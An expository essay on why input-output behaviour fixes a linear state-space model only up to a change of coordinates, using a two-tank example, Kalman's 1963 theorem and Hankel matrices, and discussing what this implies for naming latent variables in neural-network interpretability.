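# State-space realisation non-uniqueness and whether interpretability can uniquely name a model's latent variables

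## What a hidden state is and what it means to identify it

In control theory, a realisation of a system is a set of equations with internal variables that reproduces how the system's outputs respond to its inputs. Realisations are not unique, because many sets of equations with different internal variables give exactly the same responses. Interpretability researchers try to explain what trained neural networks compute internally, and they assign meanings to unlabelled internal variables. The non-uniqueness of realisations may limit what they can name, depending on what they can observe and what they want the names to refer to.

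Suppose two engineers study the same recording from a sealed cabinet with a water inlet and one dial. After someone pours in a litre, the dial shows 1, then 0.7, 0.53 and 0.427 at one-minute intervals. The first engineer concludes that the cabinet holds two separate tanks, that each receives half of the water, and that the dial shows their total. One tank loses 10% of its contents every minute and the other loses 50%. The second engineer concludes that the tanks are connected, that all the water enters the front tank, and that the dial shows that tank alone. Every minute, each tank keeps 70% of its contents, passes 20% to the other and loses 10%.

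The two models predict the same readings for any pattern of pouring, but one engineer describes a slow tank and a fast tank, and the other describes a front tank and a back tank. The front level equals slow plus fast. The back level equals slow minus fast, a quantity that no tank in the first design contains. Pharmacologists face this problem in practice, because a model in which the body clears a drug from the blood can predict the same blood concentrations as a model in which it clears the drug from other tissue.

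In *Mathematical Description of Linear Dynamical Systems* (1963), the engineer Rudolf Kalman asked which of the "possibly very many" realisations of a recorded response is the actual system. He proved that, for linear systems whose equations don't change over time, the smallest realisations differ only by an invertible change of coordinates.

### States, latent units and readouts

An input is whatever acts on the system from outside (the water), and an output is a variable an observer can record directly (the dial). The behaviour is the set of all input histories paired with the output histories they produce. Kalman described the state as the least information about the past that is enough to predict the past's effect on the future. In the cabinet, the state is two numbers, because someone who knows both water levels doesn't also need to know when the water went in.

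In a linear state-space model, this becomes x(t+1) = Ax(t) + Bu(t) and y(t) = Cx(t), where u is the input, x the state and y the output. In the first engineer's model, A has 0.9 and 0.5 on its diagonal and zeros elsewhere, both entries of B are 0.5, and both entries of C are 1. The state x need not be a physical thing. Willems (2008), in *Linear State Space Systems & Realization Theory*, observed that states often have a clear physical meaning, but in many applications engineers introduce them mainly to make the equations recursive, so that each step depends only on the one before. He treated states as latent variables, internal to the system.

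Neural networks have latent variables too. A latent unit is one coordinate of a network's hidden representation, such as the twelfth of 64 numbers that the network computes from a photograph. An autoencoder is a network that compresses its input into latent units and then rebuilds the input from them. It might reduce a picture of a face to ten numbers, then rebuild the picture from those numbers. A world model encodes observations as a latent state and predicts how that state will change, often given an action. A robot might encode a camera image as a state and predict the state that will follow a push to the left. Researchers use the term "world model" loosely. *A Unifying Perspective on Causal World Models* (Kori and Russo, 2026) lists simulators, next-observation predictors and even the implicit knowledge in large generative models among its uses.

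A linear probe is a weighted sum of latent units that a researcher fits after training to compute a named quantity, such as the position of a cup in the image. It is one kind of readout, like the matrix C in the state-space equations.

### How much ambiguity remains

The strictest standard of identifiability requires any two models that fit the evidence equally well to be the same model. Kori and Russo think this is rarely the right target. In their example, a robot faces a red block and a blue block, and two world models store the blocks in opposite slots. If the actions are relabelled to match, the models can produce identical predictions and decisions, and nobody would want to say they describe different worlds.

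So researchers use a weaker standard. A representation is identifiable up to a set of transformations if any two models that fit the evidence equally well differ only by a transformation in that set. The evidence then determines only a class of equivalent models. *Symmetries of Neural Networks*, a set of statistical notes, makes the same point about network weights: when many settings produce the same input-output map, we can identify at most the class of those settings. How serious this limitation is depends on which transformations the set contains.

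In this example, each scene has two true variables, the position c of a cup and the position k of a knife. Each scene is a point on a plot with c on the horizontal axis and k on the vertical axis. A model with two latent units gives a second plot of the same scenes, with one axis for each unit. The table compares the two plots, from the worst case for naming the latent variables to the best.

| Remaining ambiguity | What the two units might hold | What happens to the grid | What is still nameable |
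|---|---|---|---|
| Any smooth invertible map | The point (c, k) swirled about the centre, outer points further than inner ones | Its lines bend | Only the state as a whole: which scenes differ, and how many variables there are |
| Any invertible matrix | 2c + k and c + k | Squares become parallelograms | Also straight lines, and any quantity that a weighted sum can compute |
| Orthogonal transformations | (c + k)/√2 and (c − k)/√2 | It turns or flips, and keeps its shape | Also distances and angles between scenes |
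| Scalings with reordering | 3k and −0.5c | Squares become rectangles, and axes may swap | Each variable separately, without its unit or direction |
| Signed permutations | −k and c | Axes swap or flip | Each variable separately, with its scale |

The second row still represents the cup. Subtracting the second unit from the first recovers c exactly, so a linear probe would find it. Lengths and angles do change, which matters because researchers often use the angle between two inputs' vectors to judge whether a network represents them as similar. Cain (2026) tested this directly in *Gauge Freedom and Metric Dependence in Neural Representation Spaces*. If a layer's output h feeds a linear map W, then replacing h by Dh and W by WD⁻¹, for any invertible matrix D, leaves the network's function unchanged, since WD⁻¹Dh = Wh.

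Cain did this to a small network trained on handwritten digits. The predictions were identical before and after, but the cosine similarity between pairs of hidden vectors shifted by 0.13 on average. The lists of each image's ten nearest neighbours had a mean overlap of 0.72, measured as the number of shared entries divided by the number of distinct entries across both lists. Cain reads this as about 28% of neighbours changing, which is a little too high, because an overlap of 0.72 means that one or two of the ten entries in each list changed. A convolutional network trained on photographs gave nearly the same overlap. The effect is moderate, but it comes entirely from a choice of coordinates that does not affect the network's predictions.

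When a learned state differs from the true one only by an orthogonal transformation, distances and angles are preserved, but each unit can still mix several variables. *DSReg* (Zheng, Klindt and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a household robot that must slide a cup to the left without moving a nearby knife. With the units in the third row of the table, raising the first unit by 1 moves both the cup and the knife by about 0.71. Prediction doesn't suffer, because the two units together still contain all the information about the scene. The mixing causes problems when a controller, or a person testing a hypothesis, assumes that each unit represents a single variable.

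The fourth row is better than the third for naming because scaling keeps variables apart, whereas a rotation mixes them. Its set of transformations is not a subset of the third's, though, since scaling distorts distances that a rotation would preserve. The transformations in both sets are exactly the signed permutations. Few people mind this last ambiguity. *Statistical and Structural Identifiability in Representation Learning* (Nelson, Fumero and colleagues, 2026) points out that there is no reasonable way to decide which latent variable comes first, or whether an object's horizontal position should run from left to right or from right to left.

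Some results do not fit neatly on this list. *A Dialogue between Causal and Traditional Representation Learning* (2026) describes recovery up to reordering and a separate invertible function of each variable, so a unit might hold the cube of the cup's position. That unit can still be named "cup position", but equal changes in its value no longer correspond to equal distances on the table. A weaker result recovers only blocks of variables. For example, a block of two units might mix the cup's position and speed with each other but with no other variable, so the block can be named but the individual units cannot.

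### Agreement between runs and agreement with the world

So far "identify" has meant two different things. Nelson and colleagues distinguish finding the same latent units when the same network is trained twice from the stronger finding that those units are real. A researcher who has only the first result may feel that it establishes the second.

Statistical identifiability means that different training runs learn the same representation, up to a set of transformations H. Let f and f′ be the representation functions from any two runs that reach the minimum of the loss, the quantity that training reduces. The representation is statistically identifiable up to H if some h in H makes h(f′) match f to within a tolerance ε. Structural identifiability instead relates each run to unobserved variables u, which are assumed to have generated the data. It holds if, for every run that reaches the minimum,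 some h in H makes h(f) match u to within ε. Both definitions assume unlimited data and perfect training. Nelson and colleagues trace statistical identifiability to the textbook condition that different parameter values must give different probability distributions. They trace structural identifiability to econometrics, where Koopmans and Reiersøl asked in 1950 whether only one structure within a model could have generated the observed distribution.

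With exact matching, the structural kind implies the statistical kind, because two runs that both match the world up to H also match each other up to H. The converse fails, as Nelson and colleagues illustrate with a misspecified regression. Suppose the truth is y = x², with x spread evenly between 0 and 1. Given enough data, every analyst who fits a straight line gets y = x − 1/6. The slope of 1 is reproducible, but the process that made the data has no constant slope. The fit still identifies something about the world, which is the straight line nearest to the curve.

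The same thing happens with latent variables. A researcher might run principal component analysis, which finds the perpendicular directions along which data vary most, on the positions of the cup and the knife, c and k. If the two positions vary equally and tend to move together, every run on a large enough sample gives (c + k)/√2 as the first component and (c − k)/√2 as the second, up to sign. The result is statistically identifiable up to signed permutation, the best row of the table, but each component mixes the two positions. Someone who knew only that the components recur could easily mistake them for the positions of the individual objects.

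Nelson and colleagues also discuss the masked autoencoder, a case closer to current practice. It fills in hidden parts of its input, usually imperfectly, so its representations could be the same in every run and still correspond only to an approximation of the process that generated the data. Finding the same latent unit in repeated training runs is good evidence that it is not an accident of the random seed, but a researcher needs more evidence to establish what the unit means.

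### The argument

The case against unique names for latent variables runs as follows.

1. Some set of transformations leaves the evidence about a latent variable unchanged.
2. Those transformations change what each coordinate stands for.
3. So the evidence does not fix what a coordinate stands for.

The conclusion follows if both premises hold for the same set of transformations. For example, signed permutations satisfy premise 1 almost everywhere but do little harm under premise 2, because they only reorder the names and reverse some scales.

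Whether premise 1 holds for a more damaging set depends on what counts as evidence. It holds if behaviour is the only evidence, as the two engineers found. Noise alone does not remove the ambiguity. DePasquale Lab's *Understanding Non-Identifiability in Linear Dynamical Systems* gives a worked example in which transformed copies of a noisy linear system, with the noise transformed to match, have identical likelihoods and predictions.

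Interpretability researchers can inspect a network's internals as well as its behaviour. Cain's altered network has different weights from the original, so anyone who can read the weights can tell the two apart. But even full access to a network may leave more than one account of it. *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once* (2025) reports that many incompatible explanations of a behaviour can coexist even when each must predict the behaviour and line up causally with the network's internal states. The explanations differ in the algorithm they propose, or in where they place it inside the network. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) argues that non-identifiability is why explanations fail on new data or shift with small design choices. It acknowledges, however, that identifiability is for now "just a conceptual analogy" in this field, because nobody has yet set interpretability up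 as a formal problem of statistical inference. Demonstrations therefore support premise 1 for network internals, but there is no general theorem like Kalman's.

The structure of the data can also shrink the set. If the positions of the cup and the knife are independent and each spread evenly over an interval, the plotted scenes fill a square, and a rotated square looks different from an upright one. If the positions independently follow the same bell curve, the scenes form a round cloud that looks the same after any rotation. Zheng and colleagues work with the round case and take their evidence from which parts of the observation each variable affects.

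Interventions, in which someone changes a variable and observes the effect, are often stronger still. *Multi-Domain Empirical Bayes for Linearly-Mixed Causal Representations* (2026) reviews results in which the remaining ambiguity depends on the interventions available. In one setting, intervening on every latent variable at least once recovers each of them up to a mixture with its direct causes. If each intervention also cuts the variable off from its causes, and the causal relations are linear, the ambiguity shrinks to scaling and reordering. However, *Unsupervised Causal Abstractions Discovery* (2026) shows that, without further assumptions, the values of a model's hidden factors can be recoded without changing how the observed variables behave, with or without interventions.

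Premise 2 assumes that names attach to coordinates. The second engineer's model has no slow tank, but half the sum of its front and back levels equals the slow tank's level at every moment. If "slow tank" names that function of the state, it refers equally well in both models. Similarly, when a representation h becomes Dh, a linear probe with weights w becomes wD⁻¹ and returns the same number for every input. Kori and Russo apply a similar idea to whole objects. In their scheme, the coordinates of a latent state need no fixed names, but each group of coordinates must keep its correspondence to one object. A robot told to push the red block can then do so even if no single number in its state is the red block's position.

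## Why input and output fix a linear system only up to a change of coordinates

The two engineers' models describe the inside of the cabinet differently, but an invertible matrix converts one into the other. One line of algebra shows that such a change of coordinates preserves a linear system's input-output behaviour. Kalman's theorem gives the converse, that the smallest realisations of the same behaviour differ only by a change of coordinates. This is harder to prove and matters more for naming latent variables.

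### One response from two sets of tanks

A pulse of size 1, applied to a system at rest, puts the state at B. The state then moves to AB, A²B and so on, and the corresponding outputs are the Markov parameters CB, CAB, CA²B and so on. Because the system is linear, its response to any other input is a sum of scaled and delayed copies of this pulse response. Two models with the same Markov parameters therefore give the same output for any input when they start from rest.

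Now describe the state by Tx instead of x, where T is any invertible matrix. The matrices become TAT⁻¹, TB and CT⁻¹, and for every k the new Markov parameters are

(CT⁻¹)(TAT⁻¹)ᵏ(TB) = CAᵏB.

Every T⁻¹ on the left stands next to a T, and the two cancel.

In the cabinet, T has rows (1, 1) and (1, −1), because the front level is slow plus fast and the back level is slow minus fast. For convenience, we measure the input in two-litre jugs, so that one jug adds a litre to each of the first engineer's tanks. This makes all the readings twice the earlier ones.

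| | First engineer | Second engineer |
|---|---|---|
| State | Slow level, fast level | Front level, back level |
| A | Rows (0.9, 0) and (0, 0.5) | Rows (0.7, 0.2) and (0.2, 0.7) |
| B | (1, 1) | (2, 0) |
| C | (1, 1) | (1, 0) |
| State after one jug | (1, 1), (0.9, 0.5), (0.81, 0.25), (0.729, 0.125) | (2, 0), (1.4, 0.4), (1.06, 0.56), (0.854, 0.604) |
| Dial | 2, 1.4, 1.06, 0.854 | 2, 1.4, 1.06, 0.854 |

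The models explain the same readings differently. The dial falls quickly at first and then more slowly. The first engineer would say it slows because the fast tank has emptied and only the slow one is left. The second would say it slows because water is returning from the back tank, whose level rises for three minutes after the pour. In the first model, no level rises after a pour and no water passes between the tanks. Someone who knew from another source that no pipe joins the tanks could reject the second model, but nobody can tell from the dial readings alone whether there is a pipe.

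### Why the smallest models differ in no other way

A minimal realisation, meaning one with as few state variables as the behaviour allows, must be controllable and observable. If the inputs can't reach some states, a smaller model can keep only the states they reach, because A never carries a reachable state to an unreachable one. If two different states produce the same outputs for ever, a smaller model can treat them as one.

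The rest of the argument uses the Hankel matrix, H, a table of the Markov parameters. Its first row is the pulse response, and each later row is the same response starting one step later than the row above. For the cabinet, the two-by-two version has rows (2, 1.4) and (1.4, 1.06). An observer can measure every entry, so H is the same for all realisations of the behaviour.

H also factors as H = OR. The controllability matrix R consists of B, AB, …, Aⁿ⁻¹B placed side by side, where n is the number of state variables, and it maps past inputs to the present state. The observability matrix O consists of C, CA, …, CAⁿ⁻¹ stacked vertically, and it maps the present state to future outputs if there is no further input. H therefore maps past inputs to future outputs through the state. Stanford's lecture notes *State-Space Realization* (2008) describe the rank of H (its number of independent rows)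 as the amount of memory about past inputs that the future outputs require.

The rank of H can't exceed the number of state variables, because past inputs affect future outputs only through the state. When a system with n state variables is controllable and observable, R and O both have rank n, and so does H. No realisation with fewer than n state variables could therefore produce H. *Minimal Realizations* (Frazzoli, 2011) uses this short argument to prove that controllable and observable systems are minimal.

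Suppose two minimal realisations, (A₁, B₁, C₁) and (A₂, B₂, C₂), have the same Markov parameters. Then both have n states and the same H, so O₁R₁ = O₂R₂.

1. Because O₂ has rank n, some matrix L satisfies LO₂ = I, the identity matrix. Let T = LO₁. Then TR₁ = LO₁R₁ = LO₂R₂ = R₂. Since R₂ has rank n, T must be invertible.
2. Because R₁ has rank n, some matrix M satisfies R₁M = I. Step 1 gives O₁R₁ = O₂TR₁, and multiplying on the right by M leaves O₁ = O₂T.
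3. The first block of R₂ = TR₁ is B₂ = TB₁. The first block of O₁ = O₂T is C₁ = C₂T, so C₂ = C₁T⁻¹.
4. Drop the first Markov parameter and move the others up one place. This shifted Hankel matrix equals O₁A₁R₁, and it also equals O₂A₂R₂. Substituting from steps 1 and 2 gives O₂TA₁R₁ = O₂A₂TR₁. Multiplying by L on the left and M on the right leaves TA₁ = A₂T, so A₂ = TA₁T⁻¹.

The matrix T pairs the state that one model reaches after some history of inputs with the state that the other model reaches after the same history. In the cabinet, a jug poured just now puts the first model at (1, 1) and the second at (2, 0). A jug poured a minute earlier puts them at (0.9, 0.5) and (1.4, 0.4). Only the matrix T with rows (1, 1) and (1, −1) sends (1, 1) to (2, 0) and (0.9, 0.5) to (1.4, 0.4). The same reasoning works in general, because the inputs can reach every state of a minimal model. De Schutter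 (2000), in *Minimal state-space realization in linear system theory*, states that exactly one similarity transformation relates any two minimal realisations of the same system.

### The size of the family

Changing the coordinates of a minimal realisation by any invertible n-by-n matrix T gives another minimal realisation, and different choices of T give different system matrices. T has n² entries, so the equivalent realisations form an n²-dimensional family.

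The cabinet has eight numbers in A, B and C (four in A, two in B and two in C), but its behaviour fixes only four. The first two readings are 2 and 1.4, and each later reading equals 1.4 times the previous one minus 0.45 times the one before that. The two starting readings and the two multipliers therefore determine the whole pulse response. The other four numbers depend on the engineer's choice of T. The gap widens quickly as the number of states grows. By De Schutter's parameter counts, a minimal system with 64 states, one input and one output has 4,224 entries in A, B and C, and a suitable choice of coordinates fixes all but 128 of them at 0 or 1.

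The standard method for computing a realisation, which Ho and Kalman published in the 1960s, involves an arbitrary choice. It builds H from measured Markov parameters, factors H into two full-rank matrices, O and R, and reads A, B and C from them. But OR also equals (OT⁻¹)(TR) for any invertible T of matching size, so the factorisation is never unique. De Schutter notes that Ho and Kalman didn't say which decomposition to use, beyond remarking that triangular matrices would work. The resulting state coordinates therefore depend on the numerical routine used to factor H.

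This assumes the observer has the whole pulse response. With a short record, the engineers may disagree about more than coordinates. Suppose they had only the first three readings, 2, 1.4 and 1.06. No one-state model fits them, because the ratio between successive readings changes. Two-state models do fit, but they can predict any fourth reading, and no similarity transformation connects models that predict different readings. Once the fourth reading, 0.854, is known, all two-state models that fit the data predict 0.7186 next. If the dial then shows something else, both engineers need a third state variable. De Schutter gives the general condition that adding a row or a column to the Hankel matrix must leave its rank unchanged, and warns that the rank may still rise as more data arrive.

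### Kalman's 1963 paper

In the early 1960s, some control engineers described systems with differential equations for a state, and others used transfer functions, which relate outputs directly to inputs. Kalman wanted to know exactly how the two descriptions were related. He treated the inputs and outputs as physical quantities, but he insisted that the state is always an "abstract quantity" that nobody can measure directly. The matrices in the state equations could then represent either abstract operations on the state or tables of numbers relative to some coordinate system. Anyone calculating must use the tables, and so must choose coordinates for the state. The inputs and outputs require no such choice because they are already concrete.

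His Theorem 3 is the continuous-time version of the result above. If a system has finitely many state variables and its response to a pulse depends only on the time since the pulse, then that response has a smallest realisation with constant matrices. A constant invertible matrix relates any two such realisations.

If the equations may change over time, T need not be constant, and the ambiguity grows. For example, a tank that keeps 90% of its contents each minute can be described by a variable equal to 2ᵗ times its level at minute t. After a single pour, this variable grows by 80% a minute, but the readout divides it by 2ᵗ, so the dial falls exactly as before. Kalman pointed out a general consequence he called surprising, that one response can have both a stable and an unstable realisation. An observer may therefore be unable to tell from the response whether the system is stable.

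He also worked through a large example with four inputs and three outputs, using hand-derived formulas and a computer. One method gave nine state variables that decay independently. A second method began with eleven, removed two that the inputs could not affect, and left nine coupled variables with quite different matrices. The responses of the two systems agreed to at least four significant digits.

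Kalman noticed that Edward Moore had already proved a matching theorem about finite automata, which are machines that move between a finite number of states as inputs arrive. Moore's 1956 theorem covers machines in which every state can be reached from every other. Among all the machines that no single experiment can distinguish from a given one, exactly one has the fewest states, up to a relabelling of those states. Kalman matched Moore's indistinguishable machines to alternative realisations, Moore's reachability condition to controllability, and pairs of indistinguishable states to pairs whose difference is unobservable. He concluded that both theorems concern "the same abstract facts".

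The ambiguity therefore does not come from linearity. The comparison also separates a state from its coordinates. Moore's theorem pairs each state of one minimal machine with exactly one state of the other, and the linear theorem does the same through T. But a linear model also describes each state by a list of numbers, its coordinates, and input and output do not determine what each coordinate means on its own.

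Automata built from parts have the same problem. A lamp that lights on every fourth press of a button needs at least four states, to record the number of presses since it last lit. A designer can store that count on two switches. In ordinary binary, the counts 0, 1, 2 and 3 become 00, 01, 10 and 11, and the second switch is on when the count is odd. With the code 00, 01, 11 and 10, the second switch is on when the count is 1 or 2. The lamp behaves the same either way, so nobody could find out what the second switch represents by watching the lamp.

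Kalman's *Lectures on Controllability and Observability* (1968) uses the automata idea to define a state. Two input histories lead to the same state if no later input could make their outputs differ. For example, a jug poured two minutes ago plus 0.45 of a jug poured now leaves the cabinet in the same state as 1.4 jugs poured one minute ago. Both engineers agree on this and every other such case without having to agree on what the tanks are.

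### What behaviour leaves out

Kalman's theorem covers only the part of a system that the inputs can affect and the outputs reveal. To describe the rest, Kalman proved that, in suitable coordinates, any linear system's state variables fall into four groups. A larger cabinet could contain a tank from each group.

| | Affects the dial | Never affects the dial |
|---|---|---|
| **The inlet can fill it** | A tank between the inlet and the dial | A tank that takes water from the inlet and drains outside |
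| **The inlet cannot fill it** | A sealed tank that drips into the dial's tank | A sealed tank that drips outside |

The variables can be divided into these groups in many ways, but the number in each group is always the same. By Theorem 7, the pulse response depends only on the group in the top left of the table, and a realisation is minimal exactly when it contains only that group. This implies Theorem 8, which Kalman labelled his main result: the pulse response identifies only the controllable and observable part of the system that produced it, and only up to a change of coordinates. Gilbert (1963), in *Controllability and Observability in Multivariable Control Systems*, blamed a series of inaccurate stability analyses on engineers who had overlooked the other parts.

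In the cabinet each group is a separate tank, but physical parts needn't line up with the groups. Kalman's own example is an electrical circuit with two branches in parallel. One branch has a resistor and an inductor, a coil that stores magnetic flux. The other has a resistor and a capacitor, which stores electric charge. Each resistor is one ohm, and the inductance and the capacitance have the same numerical value, L. Let x₁ be the flux, x₂ the charge, u the voltage that someone applies and y the total current. Then

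dx₁/dt = −x₁/L + u,

dx₂/dt = −x₂/L + u,

y = x₁/L − x₂/L + u.

The flux and the charge obey the same equation. If both start at zero, they stay numerically equal and their contributions to the current cancel, so y = u and the circuit behaves exactly like a one-ohm resistor. When someone switches on a steady voltage, the current through the coil rises as fast as the current into the capacitor falls.

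The circuit behaves like a resistor, which needs no state variables, so its smallest model has none, even though an engineer could open the box and measure both the flux and the charge. The voltage changes half their sum, which never affects the current, while half their difference affects the current but doesn't respond to the voltage. If the flux and charge start out unequal, a fading extra current reveals their difference but not their sum. In the two-tank cabinet, input-output behaviour determines the two levels up to a choice of axes, but here it doesn't determine the flux and charge even to that extent.

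The timing of measurements can also hide variables. Kalman showed that a system that is controllable and observable in continuous time can lose both properties when it is measured only at regular intervals, if the interval resonates with one of the system's oscillations. For instance, an oscillation that completes exactly one cycle between measurements appears constant.

### Models with more states than they need

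The proof assumed minimality, and without it the conclusion is false. Chakhchoukh and Opmeer's *The state space isomorphism theorem for discrete-time infinite-dimensional systems* gives the simplest counterexample, which adds to a model one state variable disconnected from the input, the output and the other state variables. The input-output behaviour is unchanged, but no invertible matrix connects the two models because they have different numbers of state variables.

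Two models can have the same number of states and predict the same readings without being related by a change of coordinates. To the first engineer's model we can add a third tank, which keeps 30% of its contents each minute and never affects the dial. In one version the inlet adds a litre to this tank with every jug, and in the other the tank receives no water. Both versions have three states and predict the same readings. The inputs can steer all three levels in the first version but only two in the second, so only the first is controllable. A change of coordinates never alters whether a system is controllable, so no T converts one version into the other.

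A spare variable can therefore hold almost anything. Kalman made this point about analogue computers, which simulate a system with electronic integrators, one for each state variable. If an engineer uses more integrators than necessary, he wrote, the redundant part depends on how the engineer derived the equations, not on the response the machine should reproduce. The redundancy is usually spread across all the integrators, so isolating it requires a change of variables. In his eleven-variable example, Kalman had to compute new coordinates before he could separate the two surplus dimensions.

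The redundant part can also be unstable. In one of Kalman's three-variable systems, the input-output relation contains only decaying terms, while a hidden variable grows more than sevenfold per unit of time. On an analogue computer, a little electrical noise would set off this growth, and the machine would eventually leave the range in which its equations hold.

Large trained networks are rarely minimal. Their designers choose the number of latent units before training, usually setting it high, and ordinary training has no step that removes units the behaviour doesn't require. So two networks with the same behaviour may differ by far more than a similarity transformation, and some of what they encode may come more from the training method than from the task. In the version where the inlet fills the third tank, a linear probe could recover that tank's level perfectly, even though the level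 never affects the dial.

Reducing the number of states isn't straightforward with real data either. De Schutter explains that noise generally gives a measured Hankel matrix full rank, so an exact fit would need as many states as the matrix's size allows. A common remedy, due to Kung, is to compute the matrix's singular values, which measure how much each independent direction contributes, and keep only those that look significant. The number of state variables then depends partly on judgement, so two careful engineers could disagree about how many there are to name.

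Kalman wrote in 1963 that "nothing is known about nonlinear problems in this context". The Stanford notes mention a later counterpart for nonlinear systems that builds on the automata approach. For neural networks, the linear theorem is best taken as a lower bound on the non-uniqueness, because linear maps are among the changes of coordinates available to a nonlinear model, which may allow many more.

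### Infinitely many states and unseen noise

The proof also required a finite number of states. Chakhchoukh and Opmeer discuss a system whose state is an infinite list of numbers and whose Markov parameters are proportional to 1/k!. For every positive number ρ, there is a realisation in which A shifts the list by one place and multiplies it by ρ. All of these realisations are minimal under the usual definition for such spaces, but no admissible change of coordinates connects any two of them. The natural candidate multiplies the kth entry by the kth power of a constant, and either this map or its inverse can stretch lists by arbitrarily large factors. Chakhchoukh and Opmeer recover the theorem by allowing a wider class of state spaces, including smaller ones containing only states reachable with finitely many inputs. A trained network has finitely many units, so this matters mainly for idealised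 models.

Many data sets don't include the inputs. Unseen random disturbances drive the system, and the researcher has only the statistics of the outputs. Changing coordinates still doesn't affect the fit, so DePasquale Lab advises against interpreting individual latent coordinates.

There is a second ambiguity, which no change of coordinates can produce. As van Schuppen, in *Stochastic realization problems*, explains, the statistics of the outputs also leave open how the noise enters the system. He illustrates this with a one-variable model, and it is easy to supply numbers. Let x be the level of a tank, relative to its average, and suppose that half of any deviation persists from each minute to the next. In the first model, a random inflow w with variance 0.875 disturbs the tank, and an independent error v with variance 1 disturbs the dial:

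x(t+1) = 0.5x(t) + w(t), y(t) = x(t) + v(t).

In the second model a single disturbance e, with variance 2, affects both:

x(t+1) = 0.5x(t) + 0.25e(t), y(t) = x(t) + e(t).

In both models, the readings have a variance of about 2.17, and the covariance between successive readings is about 0.58 and halves with each additional minute between them. If the disturbances are Gaussian, we cannot tell the models apart from any number of readings. Yet the variance of the tank's level is seven times as large in the first model as in the second, and rescaling x cannot turn two independent disturbances into one.

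Noise also weakens the test for minimality, because a noise-driven model can pass the ordinary controllability and observability tests without being minimal. Van Schuppen warns that people sometimes assume otherwise, and gives a counterexample: a family of models that includes x(t+1) = 0.5x(t) − 1.5v(t), y(t) = x(t) + v(t). This model passes both tests, but its outputs are uncorrelated over time, so a model with no state would describe them equally well.

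By convention, engineers usually write the noise model in innovation form, where the state is a prediction from past outputs and the only disturbance is the error in predicting the next output. The second tank model has this form. According to *Minimal covariance realization and system identification algorithm* (2024), any two minimal linear models in innovation form with the same output differ only by a change of coordinates, as in Kalman's theorem. The convention lets engineers compare their models, but they can't use it to determine whether the tank and the dial have separate sources of noise.

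## What no change of coordinates can alter, and how engineers choose coordinates

The two engineers disagree about tanks and pipes, but many of the quantities they calculate from their matrices are the same. The quantities that every minimal realisation shares are the system's invariants, and they are all that a recording of inputs and outputs can establish about its state. To get specific state variables, an engineer also needs either a rule for choosing coordinates or a fact about the cabinet.

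### What every minimal realisation shares

The number of state variables is an invariant, because it equals the rank of the Hankel matrix. So are the eigenvalues of A, the factors by which certain patterns in the state grow or shrink at each step. If Av = λv, then TAT⁻¹(Tv) = λTv, so λ is also an eigenvalue in the new coordinates, with eigenvector Tv. The first engineer's A has the eigenvalues 0.9 and 0.5 on its diagonal. The second engineer's model has the same eigenvalues. When the front and back levels are equal, they shrink to 0.9 of their size each minute, because each tank keeps 70% of its contents and receives 20% of the other's, while any difference between the levels halves each minute.

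The transfer function, G(z) = C(zI − A)⁻¹B, combines all the Markov parameters in one expression, CB/z + CAB/z² + CA²B/z³ + …. For the cabinet it is (2z − 1.4)/(z² − 1.4z + 0.45), and the roots of the denominator, 0.9 and 0.5, are the eigenvalues of A. Since the transfer function contains the whole pulse response, it determines every other invariant. The eigenvalues alone do not, because changing the first engineer's C from (1, 1) to (1, 2) would change the predicted readings but leave the eigenvalues the same.

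The Hankel singular values measure how strongly past inputs affect later outputs through the state. For a stable system, they are computed from two matrices. The controllability Gramian, P = BBᵀ + ABBᵀAᵀ + …, measures how easily inputs can push the state in each direction. The observability Gramian, Q = CᵀC + AᵀCᵀCA + …, measures how strongly each direction shows up in later outputs. MIT OpenCourseWare defines the Hankel singular values as the square roots of the eigenvalues of PQ. Changing coordinates turns P into TPTᵀ and Q into (T⁻¹)ᵀQT⁻¹, so PQ becomes TPQT⁻¹, which has the same eigenvalues.

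The top-left entry of P is 5.26 for the first engineer and 10.23 for the second, but both get Hankel singular values of about 5.98 and 0.62. The singular values still depend on the units of the input and output, so both would halve if the engineers measured water in litres instead of two-litre jugs.

Hankel singular values are useful partly because the number of states is so sensitive to small changes in the model. Moore (1981) pointed out in *Principal component analysis in linear systems* that arbitrarily small changes can alter the dimensions of the subspaces on which Kalman's theory depends. A tiny leak between two tanks might add a state variable, but its Hankel singular value would be tiny.

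Some invariants are sets of states. An invariant subspace is a line, plane or larger flat set through the zero state that A maps into itself. Suppose someone pours in one jug and a minute later siphons half a jug out through the inlet. In the first model, the slow tank then holds 0.4 litres and the fast tank is empty. In the second, both tanks hold 0.4 litres. Both engineers predict that the dial will read 0.4, 0.36 and 0.324, falling by 10% a minute. These states lie on an invariant line, which has direction (1, 0) in the first model and (1, 1) in the second, but the engineers agree about which histories of pouring lead to it.

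### Three rules for the same cabinet

*Model Boundary Approximation Method as a Unifying Framework for Balanced Truncation* (2019) divides any realisation into parameters that data can identify and a transformation T from some standard set of coordinates. For the cabinet, each part has four numbers. A canonical form is a rule for choosing T, so that everyone who applies the rule to the same behaviour gets the same matrices.

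Taghavian and Sjölund (2026), in *Exact model reduction by Lie symmetry groups*, derive canonical forms by starting from a model's symmetries. Their algorithm searches the model's equations for continuous changes of the parameters that leave its input-output behaviour intact. For a linear system, it finds the similarity transformations. Setting suitable matrix entries to standard values then removes the freedom to apply these transformations, and for systems with one input and one output this gives the usual canonical forms.

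The modal form uses the eigenvectors of A as axes, so each variable decays at its own rate. For the cabinet, it gives the first engineer's model, with a slow and a fast variable. But it doesn't fix the variables' scale. The University of Illinois' *state space realizations* notes that the coefficients of the response can go in either B or C. The first engineer could halve the slow variable by changing B to (0.5, 1) and C to (2, 1), and no reading would change.

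The companion form instead puts the coefficients of the transfer function directly into the matrices. In the version that Bryutkin, Levine and colleagues (2025), in *Canonical Bayesian Linear System Identification*, use, the cabinet has

A = [[0, 1], [−0.45, 1.4]], B = (0, 1), C = (−1.4, 2).

Its upper variable is 2.5 times the slow level minus 2.5 times the fast level, and its lower variable is the upper variable's value one minute later. The upper variable also equals 2.5 times the second engineer's back level. This is a coincidence in this example, because the rule uses only the transfer function and no information about a back tank.

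In the balanced form, which Moore introduced, P and Q are equal and diagonal, with the Hankel singular values on the diagonal. The balanced axes are the modal axes rotated by about 21 degrees. The first balanced variable is 0.93 times the slow level plus 0.36 times the fast level, and the second is 0.93 times the fast level minus 0.36 times the slow level. In these coordinates A is no longer diagonal, so neither variable decays independently.

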